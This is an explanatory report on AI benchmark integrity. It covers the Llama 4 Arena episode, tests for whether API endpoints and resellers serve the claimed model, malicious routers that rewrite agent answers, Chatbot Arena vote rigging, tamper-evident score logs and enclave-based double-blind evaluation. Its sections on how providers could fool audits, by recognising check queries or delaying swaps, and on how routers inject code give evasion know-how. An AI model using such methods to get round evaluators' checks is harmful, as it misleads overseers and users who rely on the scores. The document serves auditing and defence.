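Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks chatbots by the votes of visitors who compare their answers. In April 2025 Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick. In its announcement, quoted in a reader's comment on the blog thezvi, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

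The Maverick that people could download was a different model. It came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. That put it below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that visitors had voted on. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. Meta told The Verge that it was experimenting with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers were not told that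 the result did not apply to the model they could download.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised to please human voters. LMArena said it would update its rules, and from then on it scored only the unmodified Maverick.

None of the protections in the table would have helped, because the answers came from Meta and nobody had altered them. A test for substitution would have been unnecessary, since the model's name already showed that it was a different version. LMArena lacked a clear rule that the ranked model must be the one people can get. The host can easily enforce such a rule for a model like Maverick by downloading and running it. If a model stays on its developer's servers, the host has to judge from the answers whether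 it is the same one.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a statistical test for whether an API endpoint serves the advertised model. Language models generate text partly at random, so even an endpoint serving the right model rarely gives the same long answer twice. The auditor therefore collects many answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, and tests whether both sets could come from the same source.

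The test starts by lining up two answers to the same prompt and counting the positions at which they agree. It computes the average for pairs of answers from the trusted copy, for pairs from the endpoint, and for mixed pairs with one answer from each:

difference = (average within the trusted copy) + (average within the endpoint) − 2 × (average across the two)

Suppose that two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two from the endpoint agree at 16, and a pair with one answer from each agrees at 10. The difference is 12 + 16 − 2 × 10 = 8. If the same model had written all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and the difference would be close to zero. To check whether 8 could be due to chance, the auditor can randomly split all the answers into two groups, recompute the difference, and repeat a thousand times.

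With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time. The alterations were watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text) and quantisation, which stores the numbers inside a model less precisely to make it cheaper to run. The test always detected when the model had been replaced with a different one, except for some swaps between closely related Llama models, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

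Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published model. Every endpoint at Perplexity failed the test. Those at Together AI, which Liang co-founded, all passed, though the researchers had not shared their results with any provider before publication.

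A failed test does not prove that a company swapped the model, because quantisation, a watermark or a settings error can also change the answers. But some endpoints differed from the published model about as much as a different company's model would have, so anyone who benchmarked Llama through them would not have measured the published model's performance.

The method needs a trusted copy of the model. For a closed model, the only available reference is the developer's own commercial service. A host can show that the endpoint it tested differs from the commercial service, but if the two match, it still doesn't know which model either one is running.

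### How a provider can pass

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to get around such audits. They began with simple checks. In earlier work, a program trained to recognise models by their style told different models apart about 98% of the time, but it did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantised version. Asking a model what it is reveals at most its family, and a hidden instruction can make it name a different one. Quantisation also hardly changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2% on the knowledge test MMLU, and a quantised version scored 77.8%.

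The sampling test was also weaker than it had looked. On smaller models, Cai and colleagues detected quantisation less than 20% of the time. On larger ones, the test worked until they mixed answers from the original and quantised models. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantised model, the test flagged the endpoint about as often as it would flag one serving only the original.

Comparing log probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to each possible next word, is more sensitive. In its account of earlier methods, *DiFR* (2025) describes a version that checks where the endpoint's words rank among the choices a local copy would have made. But the auditor needs a copy of the model to calculate log probabilities, which rules out closed models. A provider can also stop publishing its own log probabilities, and several have restricted this kind of information.

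Later tests cost less. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to choose at random from short lists, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and these preferences differ from model to model. For the four models they examined most closely, fifty answers to each of five such prompts were enough to decide correctly more than 99.5% of the time whether the service was running the model it claimed. Auditing one of these models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, once they had collected 5,000 reference answers.

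This test's weakness is false alarms. Miao and colleagues tried it on the same model with different settings or instructions. When they told DeepSeek's model to answer in lowercase or in a certain file format, the test flagged it in at least 99% of audits. A benchmark host would have to know and copy the settings of the product on sale before accusing anyone of a swap.

### Resold models

Some researchers can't buy access to leading models directly, because the price is too high or the developer doesn't sell in their country. They may turn to shadow APIs, services that resell access without explaining where the answers come from. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 research papers, most of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

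Zhang and colleagues bought access to eight models from each of three services, for 24 endpoints in total. They used a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised, and another three matched poorly. In a trial on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of the cases where the model was the one claimed. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one of the 24 endpoints.

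The fingerprints are less reliable for identifying the substitute model. Two services seemed to answer requests for GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a small and much older model. But they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, and a model that small could hardly do so well. The tool can only name models in its database, so it may have returned the nearest match to a model outside it.

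Gemini 2.5 Flash had the correct fingerprint at all three services, yet its score on the medical test MedQA fell from 83.82% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services used the genuine model but reduced its reasoning to save money. A host that tested the model through any of these services would have published less than half its true score, even after checking its identity.

In November 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues reported on 20 such intermediaries, or relays, that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually got right and cheaper models missed, asked each question five times, and compared the results with answers bought from the developer. Seven of the ten cheap relays differed noticeably from the developer on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The model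 that the worst relay sold as Claude Opus 5 got 41% of answers right, compared with 100% for the official service.

A difference this large between cheap and expensive relays would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues found no link.

The relays also changed over time. Wu, Zhao and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine failed both times, five failed only the first time and two only the second. One relay that charged the official price matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round but was 25 percentage points worse in the second. When given the same question repeatedly, it sometimes answered that the 2026 Super Bowl had not happened yet and sometimes answered correctly. The relay may have been sending part of its traffic to an older model.

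Relays may also add instructions. For a question that OpenAI counted as 36 tokens (word fragments), two relays reported 4,416. Either a long hidden instruction or a false token count would explain the difference. Instructions can affect results as much as the model does. In an early pilot by Wu, Zhao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 went from 6 to 20 correct answers out of 40 after they removed an instruction about refusing.

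### Routers that change the answers

A relay decrypts each request before passing it on, so it can read every test item and rewrite every answer, even if the connections on both sides are well encrypted. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free relays, which they call routers, in *Your Agent Is Mine*. Nine inserted malicious code into the answers. Seventeen used login details for Amazon's cloud that the researchers had planted as bait, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet.

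In a benchmark for AI agents, the host's software runs the commands in the model's answers. By altering those answers, a router could therefore run code in the host's sandbox without attacking it directly. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that an altered response can also change the code an agent is working on, so a router could change the score. In the transcript, the change would appear to be the model's work.

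Signatures from the developer would expose such changes, but Liu and colleagues found no provider that enforces this kind of protection all the way from the customer to the model. They tested defences that customers can use on their own, including a filter that blocks any command not explicitly allowed and a log that nobody can alter. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes a router that decrypts messages only inside protected hardware. For a published score, connecting directly to the developer is simpler. If that isn't possible, the host should name the intermediary next to the score.

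### Sixty spot checks

Suppose an endpoint sends 5% of its requests, chosen at random, to another model. The host makes 60 random checks, and each check is infallible, meaning that it always recognises the other model's answer and never raises a false alarm. One check misses the swap with probability 0.95, because it usually gets an answer from the right model. All 60 miss it with probability

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

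or about 4.6%. This is a good result for 60 questions, but real checks are not infallible.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the general formula. If a share ε of the requests goes to another model and a check recognises that model's answer with probability q, then m checks all miss it with probability (1 − εq)^m. With ε at 5%, the results are:

| Chance that a check recognises a substituted answer | Chance that 60 checks all miss the swap | Checks needed to catch it 95% of the time |
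|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6% | 60 |
| 50% | 22% | 120 |
| 20% | 55% | 300 |
| 10% | 74% | 600 |

False alarms make substitution harder to detect. If each check wrongly flags a genuine answer 1% of the time, 60 checks have a 45% chance of raising at least one false alarm against an honest developer. If the host acted only after three alarms, its chance of wrongly acting against an honest developer would fall to about 2%. But it would then miss the 5% swap about 30% of the time, even if its checks recognised every substituted answer.

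Most real tests can't judge a single answer. They look for a shift in the average, which hardly moves if only a small share of answers is substituted. *KBF* (2026) tests models with facts at the edge of their knowledge. When the substitute was about as capable as the original, one round of this test caught the endpoint 95% of the time only if it redirected at least 34% to 75% of its requests to the substitute. A second round lowered that minimum share to between 22% and 55%.

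Detection also depends heavily on which model is substituted. Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested their questions on mixtures of genuine and substituted answers. They detected the substitution every time when a quarter of the answers supposedly from GPT-6 Astra came from Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 4% of the time when the same share came from OpenAI's own cheaper GPT-6 Luna. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers had chosen questions that could tell these particular models apart.

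*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual odd answers instead of a shift in the average. An honest provider's unusual settings tend to make all its answers slightly less typical of the model, while using another model for some requests adds a few answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give. The method should therefore be better at detecting small swaps, as long as the other model's answers stand out.

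A benchmark host may not need to catch every small substitution. If a better model answers a random 5% of the questions, the score can rise by at most five percentage points. If that model is right 20 percentage points more often, the score rises by only one point. A developer would gain more by redirecting only the questions on which its own model is unsure. Random checks that use only easy questions would never reveal this redirection, so the host should include hard ones.

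### When the endpoint recognises the checks

These calculations assume that a check is as likely to be redirected as any other request. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming questions with known benchmarks and uses the genuine model to answer any that are similar. For checks handled this way, ε in the formula is zero, so they cannot detect the swap, however many are sent. The five prompts used by Miao and colleagues would be easy to recognise, since few customers ask for a random letter 50 times.

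An endpoint can also wait before swapping models. Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that one of the malicious routers behaved well for its first 50 requests, and another attacked only agents working without supervision on projects in two particular programming languages. If an endpoint started swapping models only after 50 requests, only the last ten of the 60 infallible checks could detect the 5% swap, and there would be about a 60% chance that all ten missed it.

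A reseller that wants to save money gives the auditor a better model and ordinary customers a cheaper one. A developer that wants a high benchmark score has the same incentive to switch models, and it can use the host's certificate to identify exactly which requests to answer with the better model. More checks over that connection would only confirm that the better model is answering those requests.

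The host therefore has to collect answers in two places. It can mix control questions into the benchmark run and ask the product on sale the same questions, using a customer account that the developer can't trace to the host. The control questions should resemble the test items so that the developer can't pick them out, but they must not be real items, because the developer may keep them. If the two sets of answers differ by more than chance and settings can explain, the score does not describe the product.

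The host should repeat the purchase after publishing the score, since a developer could sell the better model for a week and then replace it. A later difference in results may also come from a legitimate update, so the host should record the model version and date with each score. Cai and colleagues consider proof from the hardware more robust, but it works only if the developer agrees to provide it.

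## Changing published rankings: vote rigging at Chatbot Arena

A host can put the right questions to the right model and still publish a false ranking if someone changes the results after the model answers. On most platforms, this requires access to the results database, but Chatbot Arena lets the public vote on which answers are better, so any visitor can try to change the ranking by voting.

Chatbot Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The company that runs it, Arena, was formerly called LMArena. AI companies often quote the site's rankings when they release a model. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

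### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and then learns which models wrote the answers. Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that describes each competitor's strength with a single number. On the scale that Arena uses, which comes from the Elo ratings of chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

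P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means A should win 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means 51.4%. The site originally adjusted the ratings after every vote, as chess organisations do after every game. It now calculates all the ratings at once, choosing the set that best fits all the votes.

Suppose a model has played 10,000 matches and won half of them, and its opponents' ratings stay the same. If an attacker adds 500 false wins, the model has 5,500 wins and 5,000 losses, and its rating rises by

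400 × log10(5,500 / 5,000) ≈ 17 points

| False wins added | Gain for a model with 10,000 honest votes | Gain for a model with 50,000 honest votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 points | 1 point |
| 500 | 17 points | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 32 points | 7 points |

### Recognising an anonymous model

To vote for a particular model, an attacker has to recognise its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time. Arena throws out votes when an answer contains a model's name, but an attacker might get around this by asking the model to write its name in code.

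The other way to identify a model was to learn its style. The researchers sent the same prompts to 22 models, collected 50 answers from each model to each prompt, and trained a simple program to tell the models apart by the words they used. With the best prompts, the program correctly judged whether an answer came from the target model more than 95% of the time. Math questions and prompts in languages other than English worked particularly well.

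Anonymity gives the ranking the least protection against model developers, who have the most to gain from rigging it. A developer can recognise its own model by looking up the answer in a log of everything the model has written, or by watermarking the model's text.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues then simulated attacks on a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million real votes. Their attacker voted only when the program recognised the target.

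| Target model | Change in rank | False votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental version) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Most of the attacker's effort goes into waiting for the target model to appear. A person sending one prompt a minute, day and night, would need a month to raise Gemini one place in the rankings. A program could do it much faster if the host allowed it.

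### Voting on other models' matches

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that the matches this attacker skips are also useful, because a model moves up the ranking when a rival moves down. If a rival has won half of its 10,000 matches and an attacker adds 200 false losses, the rival's rating falls by 400 × log10(5,200 / 5,000), or about 7 points. A model that was five points behind the rival is then ahead of it without having taken part in any of those 200 matches.

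The attacker tries to recognise both models in every match and casts whichever vote most helps the target catch up with the model ranked just above it. In simulations with 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, 20,000 manipulated votes raised the target by about ten places on average. Voting only in the target's own matches raised it by about four. Even when the target appeared in none of the new matches, the broader strategy raised it by five or six places.

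Min and colleagues write that "hundreds" of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. Their attacker votes in every match, so this figure should be compared with the number of prompts in the table above. The different way of counting is part of why their attack seems to take much less work than the earlier one.

The ten-place gain also depends on the attacker always knowing which models are being compared. A more realistic simulation, with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, included other voters and gave the attacker a recognition program that was right about 79% of the time on new prompts. The gain was about five places for an attacker with the full voting history and three for one who could see only the public ratings. The targets were also fairly weak models, starting at about 92nd place on average in the main simulations, where a ten-place gain would matter to few buyers.

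The top of a ranking can be vulnerable too, at least when there are few votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Their attacker voted for the target model whenever it appeared and otherwise for the worse of the two models. Adding up to 10,000 votes this way could bring any of 15 models into the top five. Moving up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the data set, so the same gain would take something like 100,000 votes on Arena's main text ranking, which has more than five million.

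### Rigging a ranking with honest votes

Fleisig and colleagues also tested two attacks that need no false votes. In one, the attacker asks questions on which the target model does unusually well, then votes honestly. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added matches with Hungarian prompts. The attacker doesn't have to recognise the model. A filter for dishonest voters would have trouble detecting this attack, because each vote is a fair judgement of the two answers.

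In the other attack, the attacker submits extra models to the ranking. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single number per competitor explains all the results, but language models beat certain opponents more often than their ratings predict. Adding copies of such an opponent gives the promoted model more easy matches than its rivals get. With ten copies of the most helpful opponent, one model rose from 19th to 4th place, although most gained between one and seven places. Even without an attack, including or leaving out one family of models moved others by up to four places.

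### Defences against vote rigging

One defence is to make the attack more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues add up the costs of the recognition program, the user accounts and the individual votes or prompts. On a site with no defences, the only significant cost is the program, at about $440. If the host ignores repeated prompts, the attacker has to prepare a new prompt and retrain the program for each match, which costs about $2.20. Lifting Gemini by one place would then cost about $99,000. That would deter most vandals but perhaps not a large AI company, which could also avoid the extra cost by watermarking its own model's text.

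A host can also look for people who vote strangely. Huang, Nasr and colleagues compared each user's votes with those expected from honest users. This exposed attackers who voted at random when the target model was absent, but not those who followed the published ranking in such matches. The researchers suggest publishing slightly wrong ratings to detect users who copy them, though this conflicts with the host's aim of publishing a correct ranking. In simulations by Min and colleagues, the strongest attacker could cut the detection rate to 20% by casting about 20% normal votes, which reduced the gain in rank by less than 15%.

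Min and colleagues also tried discarding surprising results. Their strictest filter removed a vote if the losing model had been expected to win more than 70% of the time, but the broader strategy still gained six or seven places. Such a filter would distort even a ranking with no rigged votes, because a model with a 75% chance of winning should lose a quarter of its matches, and deleting those losses makes it look stronger than it is.

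Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering slanted prompts by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. They also tested a formula that counters copied models by giving more weight to wins by strong models. The formula cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places. A limit on submitting similar models would be simpler.

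All these attacks were simulated. In January 2025 the site's operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the real ranking. This is only mildly reassuring, since an attacker who imitates honest voters would be hard to notice.

### Private tests and the best of 27 versions

A company can also improve its position by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on two million matches and 243 models. It found that a few companies tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site and published only the score of their preferred version. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images.

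A company that publishes only its best score gains an advantage from luck alone. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. This doesn't answer the objection, because publishing only the best score exploits that margin.

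The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. Arena objected that such numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That is plausible if all the versions are equally good, because a rating based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 such ratings would be about 14 points too high on average.

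Real versions differ, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Arena considers this a benefit because the site helps companies find their best model. But the winner is the version Arena's voters like best, which may not be best for other purposes.

Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show for certain how people would vote. The result still suggests that a company can train for the kind of prompt Arena's visitors write.

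The two sides disagreed less than it seemed about who gets the data. Arena said the study put open models' share of the data at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covered only models whose developers had released everything. Including models with only downloadable weights brings the study's total to 38.6%. Both sides also had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters models on the site.

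### What Arena does now

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result, including those of private tests, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time, but Arena has done neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets companies test several unreleased versions as capacity allows. Arena sends these results only to the company, which can withdraw a version during the test. Once a public model's test has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

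If a company releases a model that it has tested anonymously, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) dates this label to 18 September 2025. New votes gradually reduce any lead that the chosen version owes to luck. If 3,000 votes from the private test still count and 2,000 new ones arrive, an undeserved lead of 11 points shrinks to about 7. The label does not correct for companies tuning versions to please Arena's voters.

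To close the gap that Llama 4 exposed, Arena also now requires companies that get a score before release to confirm in writing that they will release the same model, and it removes the model from the ranking if the released version differs. It now publishes a list of retired models as well. Singh and colleagues had found that the site had listed only 47 of the 205 models it had effectively retired.

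LMArena added a filter against false votes in September 2025. It removes the votes of users whose voting patterns are statistically unusual, but LMArena has not said how well it works. The ranking software and some of the votes are public, so outsiders can check LMArena's method, but they can't recompute the whole ranking or look for rigging in the unpublished votes.

### Editing the results database

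An employee with database access, or an intruder with that employee's password, can change a score without casting any votes. The test items, answers and scorer remain correct, so the safeguards on them will not reveal the change.

Separation of duties means that nobody can produce and publish a score alone. One person might run the test, another approve the result and a third manage the database. A company that wants to buy a better score then has to bribe at least two people. This works only if each person's access is also separate, because one bribe is enough if the database administrator can reset everybody's password. A host with a staff of three could ask an outside partner, such as a university, to approve the results.

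If the scorer signs each result, an administrator without the scorer's key can't change a score from 64 to 88 without invalidating the signature. But the administrator can still delete the record of a poor result, and the signatures on the remaining records will all be valid.

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. If the host discovers a mistake, it adds a correction and leaves the original in place. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, for example, such a log would have kept the scores from the faulty version next to the new ones. Software enforces the rule, so somebody with full control of the machine can get around it by replacing the software or editing the file directly.

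A hash chain lets other people detect such an edit. Each entry contains the hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it, and the host computes the new entry's fingerprint from its whole contents, including the previous entry's fingerprint. Here is a chain of three test scores. Its toy fingerprint, which can be checked by hand, is the last three digits of the sum of 7 times the previous fingerprint and 13 times the score.

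| Record | Score | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (model A) | 81 | 000 | 7 × 0 + 13 × 81 = 1,053 | 053 |
| 2 (model B) | 64 | 053 | 7 × 53 + 13 × 64 = 1,203 | 203 |
| 3 (model C) | 77 | 203 | 7 × 203 + 13 × 77 = 2,422 | 422 |

An administrator changes model B's score from 64 to 88, which puts it in first place. The fingerprint of record 2 becomes 515, because 7 × 53 + 13 × 88 = 1,515. But record 3 still contains the old fingerprint, 203, so anyone who checks the chain will see that somebody altered record 2. Deleting record 2 would also break the chain, because record 3 would then follow record 1, whose fingerprint is 053.

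A careful administrator would then repair record 3. Its previous fingerprint is now 515, so its own becomes 606, the last three digits of 7 × 515 + 13 × 77 = 4,606. All three records are consistent again, and nothing in the database shows that the score was ever 64. The change can be detected only if somebody outside has a copy of the original last fingerprint, 422.

The host therefore has to publish the latest fingerprint in a form it can't alter later, for example by emailing it to all participants or printing it in a newspaper. It should do this often, because an administrator can still rewrite anything added since the last publication. Participants should also compare the fingerprints they receive, in case the host keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people.

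With the toy rule, an attacker could easily find other data with the same fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this. The real fingerprint would also cover the model's name and version, the test round and the date, so changing any of them would break the chain.

None of this ensures that an entry is true. The log would preserve a wrong score from a faulty metric or 3,000 false votes from an attacker. Some of the transcripts from OpenAI's July evaluations were already false when the system recorded them, and a hash chain would have protected the false version. Once somebody discovers the problem, the host can still use the log to see when the bad data arrived and recalculate everything that depended on it.

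### A leaderboard without a central host

In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose storing the ranking's scores on a blockchain rather than with a single host. A blockchain is a hash chain that many independent computers store and extend by agreement, so an administrator who rewrote one copy would not change the others.

First, the sponsor of a test publishes a fingerprint of the encrypted questions. Companies then register a fingerprint of each model, which they may not change afterwards. Next, several independent computers run the model on the questions. Finally, auditors who don't know the model's name score the answers. All participants except any employers of the auditors put down a deposit, which they can lose for misconduct.

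The proposal lists four threats to existing rankings. Its answers to them are uneven.

| Threat | Protection in TRUST | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Companies submit only versions that did well in private tests | Companies can't change a model after registering it | Companies can test privately before they register |
| Models have seen the test questions in training | The questions stay encrypted until the test, and software looks for suspicious results | The owner of a computer that runs the test can copy the questions |
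| Groups of people rig the votes | Auditors don't know which model they are scoring and can lose their deposits | Auditors can recognise a model by its style |
| Somebody removes unfavourable results later | The blockchain keeps every score | Results from private tests never reach the blockchain |

Independent computers can run a closed model only if its developer gives them a copy, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to do. If the computers send the questions to the developer's endpoint instead, the registered fingerprint doesn't show which model answers.

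Huang, Tan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, honest auditors almost certainly make a profit and dishonest ones a loss. In their example, an honest auditor earns an average of 3 units per piece of work, and one who always votes wrongly loses 4. But the proof covers only payments within the system. A company could make cheating worthwhile by paying an auditor more than 7 units for each wrong vote, and a higher rank could easily be worth that much. The protection also holds only while fewer than a third of auditors are dishonest.

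The leaderboard is so far only a design, and Huang, Tan and colleagues report no trial of it. Their main experiments tested whether a network of auditors could find errors in models' written reasoning. The network was right 72.4% of the time, which would be poor accuracy for scoring a benchmark whose leading models are a few points apart.

A simpler option for a host that mainly wants to prove it hasn't altered old scores is to keep an ordinary hash chain and send the latest hash to every company in the ranking. The companies are rivals, so each has a reason to keep its copy and complain if the host's records stop matching it.

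## Keeping both test and model secret: double-blind evaluation

To hide its questions from the developer, a host has to run the model itself, which it can do with an open-weight model by downloading it. If the model is closed, either the developer has to give the host a copy or the host has to send its questions to the developer's computers. Epoch could access GPT-5.2 Pro only through OpenAI, so OpenAI's servers received even the FrontierMath problems that Epoch had held out.

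Developers have good reason to guard a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy could run the model without paying or remove its safeguards. According to *Double Blind Evals*, no outside evaluator seems to have ever received a readable copy of a leading closed model just to protect a benchmark.

### Promises to forget the questions

The usual compromise is a contract, known as zero data retention (ZDR), in which the developer promises to delete the test items after the model answers them. Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that customers have no evidence that the software handling their requests enforces this promise.

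In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several companies that run models for customers. Some of the affected requests were under zero retention. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to such companies, then stopped treating 125 endpoints as eligible for zero retention.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a way to detect leaked prompts. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. A benchmark host could similarly hide a fake login in a decoy question. This would expose a thief who tried the login, but not a developer who trained a model on the question.

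### How an enclave proves what it is running

The technical alternative is to send both the test and the model to a machine that neither side can inspect. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-protected area of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or change its contents.

The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. A cloud company employee who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

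The host still needs to know what software is inside the enclave before it sends the test. It finds out through remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of which code is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the evaluation program. The chip signs the list of hashes, and the host compares them with the ones it expects. The host also supplies a nonce so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report contains a public key that the enclave has just created, which lets the host set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave.

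A matching hash is useful only if the host knows which program it belongs to. The source code therefore has to be public, and everyone who builds it must get exactly the same file. Somebody also has to read the code, because an enclave protects badly designed software too. If the operating system accepts remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in after the attestation and change the evaluation program.

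### From agreement to result

*Double Blind Evals* combines these parts into a procedure for two organisations that want to keep their secrets from each other. The procedure uses PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined.

1. The developer and the host agree on what they want to test.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts PySyft on it. This party can switch the machine off but has no other special rights.
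3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange imitations of the model and the test to practise with.
5. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the host uploads the test items and its own code.
6. Each side reads the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they agreed on. They then shut it down.

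The sixth step is awkward because the code may be a trade secret. PySyft's makers have a partial solution that lets each side black out passages. The enclave confirms that a hidden passage calls only functions on an agreed list, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data over a network, so the host can be fairly confident that the hidden code will not send the test to the developer.

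### The trial with Gemini

The first trial to pair a company's closed model with another organisation's closed benchmark tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts, which no model had ever processed, came from a reserve of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model, with private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

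The AVERI trial ran on a rented Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip, both of which support enclaves. *Double Blind Evals* puts the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article and was not measured in the trial. The paper reports no scores. The trial therefore shows that two organisations can complete the procedure, which is more than OpenMined's 2024 trial with the UK institute and Anthropic showed. That earlier trial used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five test questions.

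Some of the protections were missing. Google's code for running Gemini used proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace with open ones, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code or restrict it to the agreed list. The source code of the enclave's operating system was public, but outsiders could not reproduce Google's builds because these require private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

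These gaps matter more together than separately. The security argument for enclaves assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker have no reason to collude against the customer. In this trial Google was both the cloud company and the developer, and it supplied code that AVERI could not read. Half of the paper's 30 authors also work for Google. The arrangement probably did protect the prompts from the more likely accident of ending up in an ordinary service's logs and later in training data. To protect them from a dishonest developer, AVERI would have needed another company's data centre and an independent check of the attestation.

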